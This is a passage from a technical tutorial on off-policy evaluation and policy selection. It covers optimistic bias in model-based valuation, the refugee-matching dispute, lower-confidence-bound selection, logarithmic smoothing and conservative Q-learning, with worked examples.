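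For example, suppose the old rule treated people by coin flip, so a treated person gets a weight of 2 when we evaluate a policy that would treat her. One such person had an expected outcome of 0.5 but was lucky and scored 1, and her result helped lead to a new policy that treats people like her. A cross-fitted model predicts 0.5 for her, so she contributes $0.5+2\times(1-0.5)=1.5$ to the estimate. A model trained on her record might predict 0.8, and she would then contribute $0.8+2\times(1-0.8)=1.2$. Both figures are too high, but the overfitted model's prediction is closer to her lucky score, so the correction doubles a smaller gap. If the policy had been fixed in advance, unlucky people's low scores would have offset her high one.

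Learning a new policy for each fold worked much better. Li fitted each policy to the other folds and valued it on the one left out, which reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. The result is the average value of several policies, each learned from part of the data, so it is an estimate for the learning procedure rather than for the single policy learned from the whole log. The difference was small in the two settings where Li checked it, and the procedure still removed 89% and 69% of the error when measured against the true value of the whole-log policy.

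The benchmark is narrow, because seven of its eight settings use the same people with different simulated outcomes, and all the logging was artificial. On three datasets from real randomised trials, the ordinary estimate had no material upward bias. The harmful effect of cross-fitting did reappear in records of 11,400 pairs of twins, where both siblings' outcomes were known.

### When the evaluator is a fitted model

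The analyst can also fit one model to the training data and use it to choose a policy, then fit a second model to the test data and use that to estimate the policy's value. Because the two models share no records, their random errors are independent, but they can still have the same systematic errors.

Bastani and colleagues demonstrate this with a treatment whose dose $t$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at $t=0$ to a peak at $t_0$, and then falls in a straight line back to 0 at $t=1$. The log contains every dose equally often, without noise and in unlimited quantity. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, $\hat q(t)=bt$. Writing $M$ for the outcome at the peak, least squares gives

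$$b=\frac{(1+t_0)M}{2}.$$

If the peak is at 0.9, the slope is $0.95M$. The fitted line always rises, so the best dose according to the model is 1. The predicted outcome there is $0.95M$ but the true outcome is 0, so the disappointment is $0.95M$. The true best dose, 0.9, would have achieved $M$, so the regret is $M$. Splitting the log doesn't help, because with unlimited data both halves produce the same line.

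The model's mean squared error over the log is only $0.0325M^2$, but that leaves 39% of the variation in outcomes unexplained, which might make a careful analyst suspicious. If the peak is at 0.99 instead, the unexplained share falls to 4%, while the predicted outcome at the chosen dose rises to $0.995M$ and the true outcome stays at 0. A good average fit therefore doesn't protect against choosing a bad dose, because the optimiser picks from the small region where the fit is terrible.

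With the peak at 0.9, the logged records with doses between 0.99 and 1 have an average outcome of $0.05M$, so anyone who looked at them directly would see that such doses do not work. The straight line does not show this because the other 99% of the records determine most of its slope.

A more flexible model would fit the peak, but flexible models need *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues' second example shows that regularisation can cause the same problem even when the model could represent the truth exactly. In this example, the old rule sent almost everyone to the second of two cities. One personal trait, such as work experience, raises a refugee's employment outcome by the same amount in both cities, so matching people to cities has no benefit.

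The model has one term for experience and another for any extra effect of experience in the second city. Almost everyone in the data is in the second city, so the two terms are nearly identical. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect equally between them. The fitted model implies that experience matters only half as much in the first city, so the policy sends people with little experience there. If one standard deviation of experience is worth $b$, the predicted average gain is about $0.2b$, but the true gain is zero. A second ridge model, fitted to fresh records, splits the effect in the same way and predicts the same false gain.

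In this construction, the first city's share of the records shrinks as the log grows. If its share stayed fixed, enough data would separate the two terms and the false gain would disappear. The example therefore applies to the many real logs that are large overall but contain few records of some choices a new policy would make.

The doubly robust estimator's correction keeps its estimate unbiased with either model, provided the data are fresh and the logging probabilities are known. A model's predictions alone have no such correction, and neither do the scores that a learned reward model gives to a language model's answers.

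### How common the practice is

Bastani and colleagues found 53 *Management Science* papers that relied on a model's predictions, and 35 of them used exactly the same model to choose a policy and to judge it. The researchers started with 875 keyword matches, used a language model to narrow these to 111 by title and abstract, and then read the full texts.

The most common defence, given in 25 of the 53 papers, was that the model was accurate. Nineteen reported that the estimated gain was stable when the model was refitted to subsamples, but the estimate in the linear example is also perfectly stable, and it is entirely wrong. Only four used a separate evaluation model fitted to held-out data. Nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for an optimiser having picked the policy. The survey covers one journal and does not establish how many of the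 reported gains were false.

### The refugee-matching dispute

The refugee simulation by Bastani and colleagues, in which no assignment could raise expected employment, models how resettlement agencies choose a city for each arriving refugee. Several countries have used algorithms to place thousands of people where a model predicts they will find work. In 2018, Bansak and co-authors reported in *Science* that such matching could raise refugee employment substantially.

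In the simulation, a refugee's chance of finding a job was the average of a personal score and a city score, so someone with a score of 0.6 in a city with a score of 0.2 had a 40% chance. Every city was full, so moving one refugee to a better city meant moving another to a worse one, and the changes in their chances cancelled exactly. Bastani and colleagues fitted models to 33,000 simulated cases and used them to assign groups of 1,000 new refugees to 43 cities, repeating the assignment and valuation 250 times.

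They compared three types of model. LASSO regression drops terms with weak effects. Honest random forests average many decision trees, using some records to choose each tree's splits and others to estimate its predictions. Gradient-boosted trees, which the 2018 paper used, add up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | False gain when the choosing model also judges | False gain when models refitted to resampled data judge |
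|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | Moderate | Larger |
| Honest random forests | Moderate | Mostly gone |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Extreme, around 60% | Smaller, but still large |

Bastani and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of the models, because other versions of the simulation gave larger errors for LASSO and honest forests. The refitted models used resampled versions of the same 33,000 cases, so the evidence that entirely new cases would not fix the problem comes from the linear and ridge examples, not from this simulation.

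Reweighting was unbiased for all three models but too noisy to be useful. If the 43 cities were equally large, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone to the city that the new policy picks for them. With an employment rate of 34%, the rate among 23 people has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so a relative gain of 60%, or 20 points, would be only two standard errors from zero. An agency in this position can fit a model that looks accurate but has too little data to check the gain it predicts.

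In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied with real data from Global Refuge, a large American resettlement agency. They revalued the original models and assignments from the 2018 paper with estimators that use actual outcomes, then repeated the analysis with newer Bayesian models and the arrivals of 2016. None of the people in the evaluation had been used to fit the models. The table gives the estimated gain in percentage points for the basic version of each analysis, with 95% confidence intervals. The actual employment rates were 33.7% and 34.2%.

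| Method of valuation | Original models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The choosing model's predictions | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Reweighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Doubly robust, local weights | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

The last row weights each city by the share of people who really went there among those the algorithm would send there.

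Bansak and colleagues ran ten versions of the analysis, varying the models, the logging probabilities and the treatment of small cities. The reweighted gain was higher than the model's prediction in six versions and lower in four, so the predictions were not consistently too optimistic. Every estimated gain was positive, but four of the ten reweighting intervals included zero. The versions also share much of their data, so their results are far from independent.

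These results make it unlikely that the original gains were mostly an illusion, but they are much less informative about whether the model overestimated them. A true gain of 7 points, about half the original prediction, lies well inside all three intervals for the original models. The estimates also assume that caseworkers either placed people without regard to their job prospects or used only information that the analysts also have. Finally, they assume that one refugee's placement does not affect another's chance of work, which could be false if an algorithm sent many people with the same skills to one city.

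The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Bastani and colleagues show that the original valuation method can report large gains where there are none, but they say their simulations do not prove the real policies ineffective. Bansak and colleagues show that other methods also find gains in this case. They suggest this is because their models pull predictions towards the average, a form of shrinkage, and so may have understated the differences between cities that the matching exploited.

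### Choosing a gain that the test can confirm

The refugee results show that a policy can be promising and still very hard to verify. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proposes taking the later test into account when choosing the policy. The analyst plans to estimate the gain over the behaviour policy by reweighting the test part. She then considers each candidate's expected gain and its expected *z-score*, which is the gain divided by the standard error of the estimate. A z-score of about 2 is a common threshold for statistical significance.

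A made-up case shows how the two can conflict. A shop flipped a coin for each of 2,000 customers to decide who got an offer. For the 1,000 steady customers, spending has a standard deviation of 10, and the offer raises spending by 2 on average. For the 1,000 erratic customers, the standard deviation is 100 and the average increase is 4. Spending is measured relative to each group's average. The new policy always gives steady customers the offer, and the shop must decide how often to give it to the erratic ones.

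| Chance that an erratic customer gets the offer | Expected gain per customer | Standard error | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 3.16 |
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 3.22 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2.68 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 0.94 |

Giving everyone the offer has by far the highest expected gain, but it would pass the test only about 15% of the time. If erratic customers instead get the offer with probability 0.51, the policy would pass about 90% of the time. When the new policy keeps the old probabilities for a customer, her weight is exactly 1, so her erratic spending adds no noise to the estimated difference.

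The 2025 paper proves that this pattern holds generally. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the behaviour policy and makes larger changes where the treatments differ more and outcomes vary less. Beyond that policy, along the range of best compromises between expected gain and expected z-score, any increase in expected gain lowers the expected z-score. Policies in this range randomise treatment, whereas most optimisers assign each person a single treatment.

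The analyst predicts the gains and variances from the training data and picks her compromise before seeing any test outcomes. She can look at who is in the test data, for example to respect a limit on the number of places, as long as the actions and outcomes stay hidden. If her predictions are wrong, she may choose a poor policy, but the test of that policy is still valid.

In the shop example, the policy most likely to pass the test gives up about two thirds of the available gain because that gain is hard to measure, not because there is evidence against it. The method also never chooses an action without support, such as D, however good it might be, because reweighting cannot estimate its effect.

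## Selecting by the lower confidence bound

Greedy selection treats eight successes in ten tries the same as 8,000 in 10,000, which is why it picks C from the four-action log. The lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule accounts for the amount of evidence. It ranks each candidate by a number that the candidate's true value very probably exceeds, so having few records counts against a candidate.

### The rule and its guarantee

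For every candidate $\pi$, the analyst computes a bound $L(\pi)$ from the data. She sets the bounds low enough that, with a stated probability such as 95%, every candidate's true value is at least as high as its bound. She then chooses the candidate with the highest bound, $\hat\pi$. If $\pi^*$ is the truly best candidate and all the bounds hold, then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{regret}&=V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\\&\le V(\pi^*)-L(\hat\pi)\\&\le V(\pi^*)-L(\pi^*).\end{aligned}$$

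The second line holds because the chosen candidate is worth at least its bound, and the third because no candidate has a higher bound than $\hat\pi$. Regret is therefore at most the gap between the best candidate's true value and its own bound, which doesn't depend on errors on the other candidates. If each bound is an estimate minus a margin $b(\pi)$, and each estimate is within its margin of the truth, this gap is at most $2b(\pi^*)$.

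Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) write out this argument for policies in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, but the argument is older. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) call it folklore in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and could not name its original source. They note that it applies to any decision based on data, whatever the problem's structure.

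The proof uses only the bounds for $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$, but the analyst doesn't know in advance which candidate will win. A candidate whose bound happens to be too high is more likely to win, so the optimizer's curse applies to bounds as well as to estimates. The bounds must therefore hold for all candidates at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the allowed probability of failure equally among the candidates. The margins widen only modestly as the number of candidates grows. With the standard inequality used below, going from 4 candidates to 1,000 widens every margin by about 45%.

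The same three-line argument works with any other candidate in place of $\pi^*$. If the best candidate has hardly any records, the guarantee against it is weak, but the chosen policy still can't be much worse than the best of the well-covered candidates. An analyst who promises only $L(\hat\pi)$ also won't be disappointed on any log where the bounds hold.

### The four-action log

A bound of two standard errors below the estimate is a common choice. An alternative is Hoeffding's inequality. As Jiang and Xie state it, the average of $n$ independent outcomes between 0 and 1 lies within

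$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $\delta=5\%$ the logarithm is $\ln 40$. To cover all four actions at once, the analyst gives each a quarter of the 5%, and the logarithm becomes $\ln 160$.

| Action | Estimate | Two standard errors | Hoeffding, 5% for each action | Hoeffding, 5% for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.590 | 0.586 | 0.583 |
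| B | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.585 | 0.577 |
| C | 0.800 | 0.547 | 0.371 | 0.296 |
| D | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selecting by the lower confidence bound picks B when the bound is the estimate minus two standard errors, but picks A when the bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Both bounds use the same data, so the choice changes only because one is tighter than the other.

Hoeffding's margin is wider because the inequality holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1 and any number of records. Here it is about 2.8 standard errors. The two-standard-error margin assumes the estimate is roughly normally distributed, which is fine for A and B but doubtful for C, which has only ten records. An exact binomial calculation puts C's lower bound at 0.444 instead of 0.547, at nearly the same level of confidence. The difference doesn't affect the choice here, but on another log, using the two-standard-error bound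 could lead to choosing an action like C.

The analyst's choice depends as much on how cautious she wants to be as on the formula. She selects C if she subtracts fewer than about 1.5 standard errors, B if she subtracts between 1.5 and 2.7, and A if she subtracts more. Even with Hoeffding's inequality, she would select B if she accepted a 10% failure rate for each action.

D's bound is zero because the log is compatible with any success rate for D. An untried action that always works would get the same bound, so deciding what to do about D requires a separate argument.

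### What greedy selection needs

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, compare the two rules with a single inequality. Suppose an analyst chooses the candidate with the highest score $\hat V$, however she calculated the scores. Her regret is at most

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\big[V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\big]+\big[V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)\big]\Big\}+\max_\pi\big[\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\big].$$

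The part in curly brackets is small if at least one good candidate's score isn't much too low. The last part is small only if no candidate's score is much too high, so a useful guarantee for greedy selection requires a good estimate of every candidate. The LCB rule subtracts enough from each score to make the last part zero or less, but this can as much as double the error on the good candidate.

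With the margins that cover all four actions, B's estimate could be off by up to 0.053 and C's by up to 0.504. If B is the best action, the LCB rule's regret is at most 0.106. The guarantee for greedy selection is 0.557 even leaving out D, and C's margin accounts for nearly all of it. But if C is the best action, the LCB rule's guarantee is 1.008, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1.

Buckman and colleagues also consider subtracting only a fraction $\alpha$ of the margin. In the guarantee, the error on the good candidate is then multiplied by $1+\alpha$ and the largest margin by $1-\alpha$, so the guarantee changes from that of greedy selection at $\alpha=0$ to that of the full LCB rule at $\alpha=1$. They say the best $\alpha$ is generally between 0 and 1.

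They expect greedy selection to do about as badly in practice as its poor guarantee allows. In most real problems, they argue, there are a few good policies, many mediocre ones and an enormous number of bad ones, and the data contain little information about most of them. Some policies will therefore have estimates that are far too high, and a policy picked from among these will probably be bad. The argument is informal, and much stronger for a learner that searches millions of policies than for a manager comparing four.

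Another kind of pessimism penalises candidates for differing from the behaviour policy, regardless of how uncertain their values are. On the four-action log, "always B" would change 91% of past decisions and "always A" only 9%. If the penalty is $\alpha$ times this share, A beats B whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.037. With a hundred times as many records in the same proportions, that threshold would be the same, but the LCB rule would clearly choose B under either formula. Buckman and colleagues show that such penalties are a crude special case of penalties for uncertainty, and that they may never lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data.

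### Bounds for reweighted estimates

Success rates per action are easy to bound, but a reweighted estimate is harder because a single record can have a very large weight. If the old rule took A, B and C with probabilities 0.908, 0.091 and 0.001, each record of C has a weight of 1,000 in the estimate for "always C". Hoeffding's inequality then gives that estimate a margin of nearly 14 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the bound depends on the largest possible value of a term and not on how rarely that value occurs.

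Bounds based on variance do much better. Weights average 1, so their variance can't exceed the largest weight, and Jiang and Xie point out that the error therefore grows with the square root of that weight. Swaminathan and Joachims applied this idea to choosing policies in 2015, under the name *counterfactual risk minimization*. Their method caps each weight at a level $M$ and subtracts a penalty for variance. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the bound given by Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, becomes

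$$\hat V_M(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac{2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_M(\pi)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7M\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Here $\hat V_M$ is the reweighted estimate with capped weights, and $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_M$ is the variance of its individual terms. The last term is the same for all candidates, so the ranking depends on the estimate minus a multiple of its standard error. That multiple is about 2.7 at $\delta=5\%$. Capping the weights can only lower the estimate, so any bias it adds is on the cautious side.

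Sakhi and colleagues propose replacing the cap with a logarithm. With $w_i$ for the weight of record $i$ and a setting $\lambda>0$, their *logarithmic smoothing* estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{LS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1\lambda\ln\big(1+\lambda w_i r_i\big).$$

Small weights barely change, while large ones shrink a lot. At $\lambda=0.01$, a success with a weight of 1.1 still counts as about 1.1, but one with a weight of 1,000 counts as about 240.

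The lower bound follows from a short argument. Each $w_i r_i$ averages $V(\pi)$ if the old rule supports the candidate's actions. The ratio $(1+\lambda w_i r_i)/(1+\lambda V(\pi))$ therefore averages 1, and so does the product of these ratios over independent records. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. On all other logs, taking logarithms and using $\ln(1+\lambda V)\le\lambda V$ gives

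$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat V_{\text{LS}}(\pi)-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

The subtracted term is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the highest lower bound is also the one with the highest smoothed estimate. The analyst doesn't need to compute a separate margin for each candidate, because the logarithm already penalises large weights.

The next table shows both methods applied to the four-action log, with a cap of 11 and $\lambda=1/\sqrt n$, or about 0.01. It leaves out the terms that are the same for every candidate.

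| Policy | Plain reweighting | Capped weights with variance penalty | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.597 |
| Always B | 0.629 | 0.559 | 0.596 |
| Always C | 0.807 | 0.000 | 0.193 |
| Always D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods rule out C. The variance penalty puts A clearly ahead of B, while smoothing leaves them practically tied, and a smaller $\lambda$ would put B ahead.

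These bounds require rewards that are never negative. If rewards run from −1 to 0, unsupported actions again contribute a score of 0, the best possible, and the lower bound can lie above the true value. Adding 1 to every reward fixes this. The doubly robust estimator doesn't meet the condition because its corrections can have either sign. Sakhi and colleagues leave bounds for that estimator to future work.

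### A test of selection by bounds

Sakhi and colleagues tested several selection rules on 11 public classification datasets. The action was choosing a label, as in the experiments by Dudík and colleagues. The right label earned a reward 80% of the time and any other label 20% of the time. The log came from a deliberately faulty policy that tended to pick a wrong label for some classes.

Each rule selected from four candidates: the faulty policy, an ideal policy that favoured the right labels, and two policies learned from part of the log. The experiment was run ten times per dataset, for a total of 110 runs. The table adds up the paper's per-dataset counts.

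| Selection rule | Picked the best policy | Picked one worse than the faulty policy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing | 86 | 0 | 24 |
| Implicit exploration | 80 | 0 | 30 |
| Capped weights with variance penalty | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Greedy, reweighting divided by total weight | 85 | 10 | 15 |
| Greedy, plain reweighting | 75 | 11 | 24 |

Implicit exploration is an earlier method that limits the weights by adding a small constant to each logging probability.

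Logarithmic smoothing found the best policy about as often as the better of the two greedy rules, and it never made things worse. The variance penalty was equally safe but seldom found the best policy, because its bounds were much looser. In a separate test with 256 records, the variance-penalty bound missed the true value by 92% on average, and the logarithmic smoothing bound missed it by 36%. With 16,384 records, these errors fell to 14% and 3.5%. The paper gives the cap as $1/\sqrt n$, which would keep every weight below 1 and may be a misprint for $\sqrt n$. A better cap might have produced more than ten successes.

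The greedy rules made all 21 of their bad choices on datasets with fewer than 1,500 examples. On the four datasets with more than 5,000, neither greedy rule chose a policy worse than the faulty one. In this test, then, caution helped only on small logs. The test also had only four candidates, one of them nearly perfect, so it doesn't show how the rules compare when choosing among hundreds of mediocre policies.

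### Whether caution is the best rule

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a case where greedy selection fails despite an excellent log. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the old rule took it nearly every time. The other actions succeed 25% of the time, and the log has very few records of each.

Suppose there are ten such actions with one record each, and 490 records of the good action. There is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten records is a success. Greedy selection then picks an action whose estimated success rate is 1, with a regret of 0.25. More records of the good action would not prevent this. The LCB rule picks the good action every time, because Hoeffding's inequality gives the good action a lower bound of 0.42, while an action whose only record is a success has a lower bound below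 zero.

The paper's formal result is slightly stronger than the example. For any log of at least 500 records, there are problems in which the old rule took the best action more than 90% of the time and greedy selection still has an expected regret close to 0.3. If the old rule took the best action that often, the LCB rule's expected regret shrinks towards zero as the log grows, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$ for $N$ records.

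Xiao and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study rules that pick the action with the highest value of

$$\hat q(a)+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

where $\hat q(a)$ is the average recorded outcome of action $a$ and $n_a$ is its number of records. A negative $\alpha$ gives the LCB rule, zero gives greedy selection, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule that picks the highest *upper* bound. Optimism is common when a learner can try actions and see what happens, but it seems a strange choice when there is only a fixed log.

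With the number of records for each action held fixed, each rule can be judged by its expected regret on the problem where it does worst. By this measure, all the rules are *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no possible rule has a much smaller worst-case regret. Their worst-case expected regret is on the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records of the least-tried action.

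Changing the example slightly shows why caution brings no advantage here. If the ten rare actions succeed 75% of the time instead of 25%, greedy selection and the optimistic rule almost always pick one of them, and their regret is close to zero. The LCB rule still picks the action with reward 0.5, so its regret is 0.25. Both versions have the same number of records for each action, so a worst case over all problems with those counts includes both.

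The two results are compatible because they take the worst case over different sets of problems. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the old rule took the best action at least a certain share of the time. That rules out the changed example, where each of the best actions made up one record in 500. Xiao and colleagues allow any action to be the best, however few records it has.

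Their criterion is therefore very easy to meet when some action has few records. For A, B and C on the four-action log, their theorem's bound on the worst expected regret is above 1, and even picking an action at random would satisfy it.

### Where the LCB rule is preferable

Xiao and colleagues also compare the rules on individual problems. The LCB rule does well whenever some good action has many records. The optimistic rule does well when every action worse than some good action has many records. Greedy selection reliably does well only when a good action and every action worse than it have many records, in which case the other two rules also do well.

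The LCB rule's condition is usually the easiest to meet. Suppose there are ten actions, and a random half of them have many records while the rest have one each. The LCB rule then has a better regret guarantee than the optimistic rule with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two actions, the figure is only 50%. Actual regret followed the same pattern in simulations, where the LCB rule came to have the lowest regret of the three rules on nearly all problems as the number of actions grew.

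However, logs are not random samples of actions. An old rule designed by competent people probably favoured good actions, which helps the LCB rule. If the old rule consistently avoided the best actions, perhaps because nobody had thought of them or a regulation forbade them, the optimistic rule does better. In a simulation with 100 actions where the old rule seldom took the good ones, the optimistic rule beat the other two.

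No rule is best on every problem. Suppose two actions have 100 records each, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and one action is better by 0.3. Greedy selection picks the wrong action 1.7% of the time. A rule that adds 0.1 to the first action's average picks the wrong one 0.2% of the time if the first action is better, but 7.9% of the time if the second is. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule has, on some problem, many times the regret of another reasonable rule, and that this ratio can grow without bound as the log grows.

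Choosing between the rules therefore requires deciding which problems matter most. The criterion that favours the LCB rule compares regret with the difficulty of estimating the best action's value when that action is known. Xiao and colleagues prove that the LCB rule's regret exceeds this difficulty by at most a logarithmic factor, while the regret of greedy selection and the optimistic rule can exceed it by any factor.

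In the first version of the example, the best action has 490 records, so its value is easy to estimate and the criterion penalizes a regret of 0.25 heavily. In the changed version, each of the best actions has only one record, so the criterion penalizes the LCB rule little for missing them. This matches the three-line proof, where regret depends only on the margin for the best candidate. But the criterion assumes that doing well matters most when the log is informative about the best action, and an analyst looking for good actions that have rarely been tried may disagree.

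Even when the old rule was good, the LCB rule isn't always the best choice. If the old rule took the best action more than half the time, the most frequent action in a large log is almost certainly the best one, so the analyst can choose it without looking at the outcomes. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the chance of error then falls exponentially with the number of records, much faster than the LCB rule's regret. If the old rule took the best action less often, choosing the most frequent action can fail completely. No single setting of the LCB rule's margin is optimal in both cases.

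This limitation applies when all situations are alike. With two or more kinds of situation, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, however good or bad the old rule was. They extend much of this result to sequences of decisions.

### The Bayesian objection

If the analyst trusts her prior, choosing the action with the highest posterior mean gives the best average result over the problems the prior describes, so subtracting a penalty for uncertainty cannot improve that average. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, choose greedily on posterior means for this reason. They note that the penalty does not change which action is chosen when all the estimates are equally uncertain.

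On the four-action log, the Beta(12, 8) prior gave posterior means of 0.667 for C and 0.629 for B. The values two posterior standard deviations below these means are 0.497 for C and 0.598 for B, so the cautious choice is B. If the prior is right, choosing B gives up almost four successes per hundred decisions on average, but avoids a risk of about 3% that C's true rate is below 0.5.

A hospital might accept that trade if a bad treatment would do more harm than a good one would do good. But the analyst can instead include the harm in the outcome values and keep maximising the average. This is more precise than subtracting two standard deviations, a number unrelated to how serious the harm is.

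Doubt about the prior is the better reason for caution. The Beta(60, 40) prior also reasonably describes success rates that average 0.60, and it ranks B above C. An analyst who can't decide between the two priors could score each action by the lower of its two posterior means. B then scores 0.627, C scores 0.618, and A and D both score 0.600, so she would choose B.

Xiao and colleagues cite a 1989 theorem of this kind by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler. Anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including aversion to uncertainty, chooses as if ranking options by their worst expected result over a set of probability distributions. This makes a pessimistic choice consistent, but it doesn't determine which distributions belong in the set, and C would still win if the set contained only Beta(12, 8).

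## Conservative Q-learning for sequences of decisions

The LCB rule chooses once, from a list of finished candidates. A learner that builds a policy for a sequence of decisions instead picks the highest of several noisy estimates at every step, and each overestimate is then used to compute the next estimate. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by lowering the estimated values of actions that the learned policy takes more often than the old policy did.

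### How the error accumulates

*Q-learning* is the standard method. For each logged state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the learner computes a target,

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a'),$$

and moves $\hat Q(s,a)$ towards it. It repeats this over the whole log until the values settle.

Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The target is then too high by 1.54 on average before discounting, as in a single choice among ten such options. The inflated value of $a$ then enters the maximum for the state before it. If every step adds the same bias, the total overestimate $B$ satisfies $B=\gamma(1.54+B)$, which gives

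$$B=\frac{1.54\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is about 14 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 152 at $\gamma=0.99$, although every action is worth 0. Real errors usually accumulate less than this, because one action is often clearly the best and the errors of similar actions are correlated, but a modest bias per step can still become very large.

A learner that evaluates a fixed policy averages over that policy's actions instead of taking the maximum, so the errors tend to cancel. *Actor-critic* methods replace the maximum with a separate policy, but they keep training that policy to choose actions with high estimates, which has much the same effect as taking the maximum.

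The worst errors concern actions without records. The learner fits $\hat Q$ only to logged state-action pairs, so its values for other actions are pure extrapolation, but the maximum still includes them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that during training this problem affects only actions, not states, because every $s'$ in a target comes from the log. Once in use, the policy may also reach states that the log does not contain.

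A robot that can try things out corrects many of these errors as it learns. If it overrates an action, it takes the action, receives a poor reward and lowers the estimate. A robot learning from a fixed log can't make this correction. The overrated action keeps the highest estimated value, which inflates the estimated values of the states that lead to it. Kumar and colleagues found that the problem can persist even with a million training samples.

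### The objective

An ordinary learner minimises the *Bellman error*, the average squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and its target. CQL adds two terms to it. For a policy $\pi$, the next estimate $\hat Q_{k+1}$ is the function $Q$ that minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

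The averages over $s$ and $(s,a)$ are averages over the log, and the target now follows the policy: $y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\hat Q_k(s',a')]$.

The first term in the large brackets is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ would take in the logged states, so minimising it lowers those values. The second term is subtracted, so minimising the expression raises the values of the logged actions. The two terms cancel wherever $\pi$ acts exactly as the old policy did. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much they count relative to the Bellman error, and setting $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary learner.

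In most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues replaced the first term with a soft maximum, $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. This pushes down each action's estimated value in proportion to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, so the actions with the highest estimates are pushed down most. If three actions have estimated values of 5, 1 and 1, the first receives about 96% of the downward push. The change adds about 20 lines of code to a standard learner.

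### What happens to each action

If the learner can store a separate value for every state and action, the minimum has a simple formula. The part of the objective that involves one pair is proportional to

$$\alpha\,(\pi-\beta)\,Q+\tfrac12\,\beta\,(Q-y)^2,$$

where $\pi$ and $\beta$ are the two policies' probabilities for the action, with $\beta$ measured from the log. Setting the derivative to zero gives

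$$Q=y-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi}{\beta}-1\Big).$$

The value falls if the learned policy takes the action more often than the old one, and rises if it takes the action less often.

In this example, a state has two actions. The old policy chose them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the learned policy reverses those probabilities. The table gives the changes at $\alpha=0.01$. Its last row leaves out the term that raises the values of logged actions.

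| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Learned policy | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Change in value under CQL | +0.009 | −0.080 |
| Change without the raising term | −0.001 | −0.090 |

CQL lowers the average value over the learned policy's choices by 0.071 and leaves the average over the old policy's choices unchanged. The shortfall accumulates over time, just as the overestimate did. If it were the same in every state, the estimate of the learned policy's total value would be about 7.1 too low at a discount factor of 0.99.

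### The lower bound

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's estimate of a policy's value is a lower bound if $\alpha$ is large enough. The amount needed depends on how far the policy departs from the old one in each state:

$$g(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\beta(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

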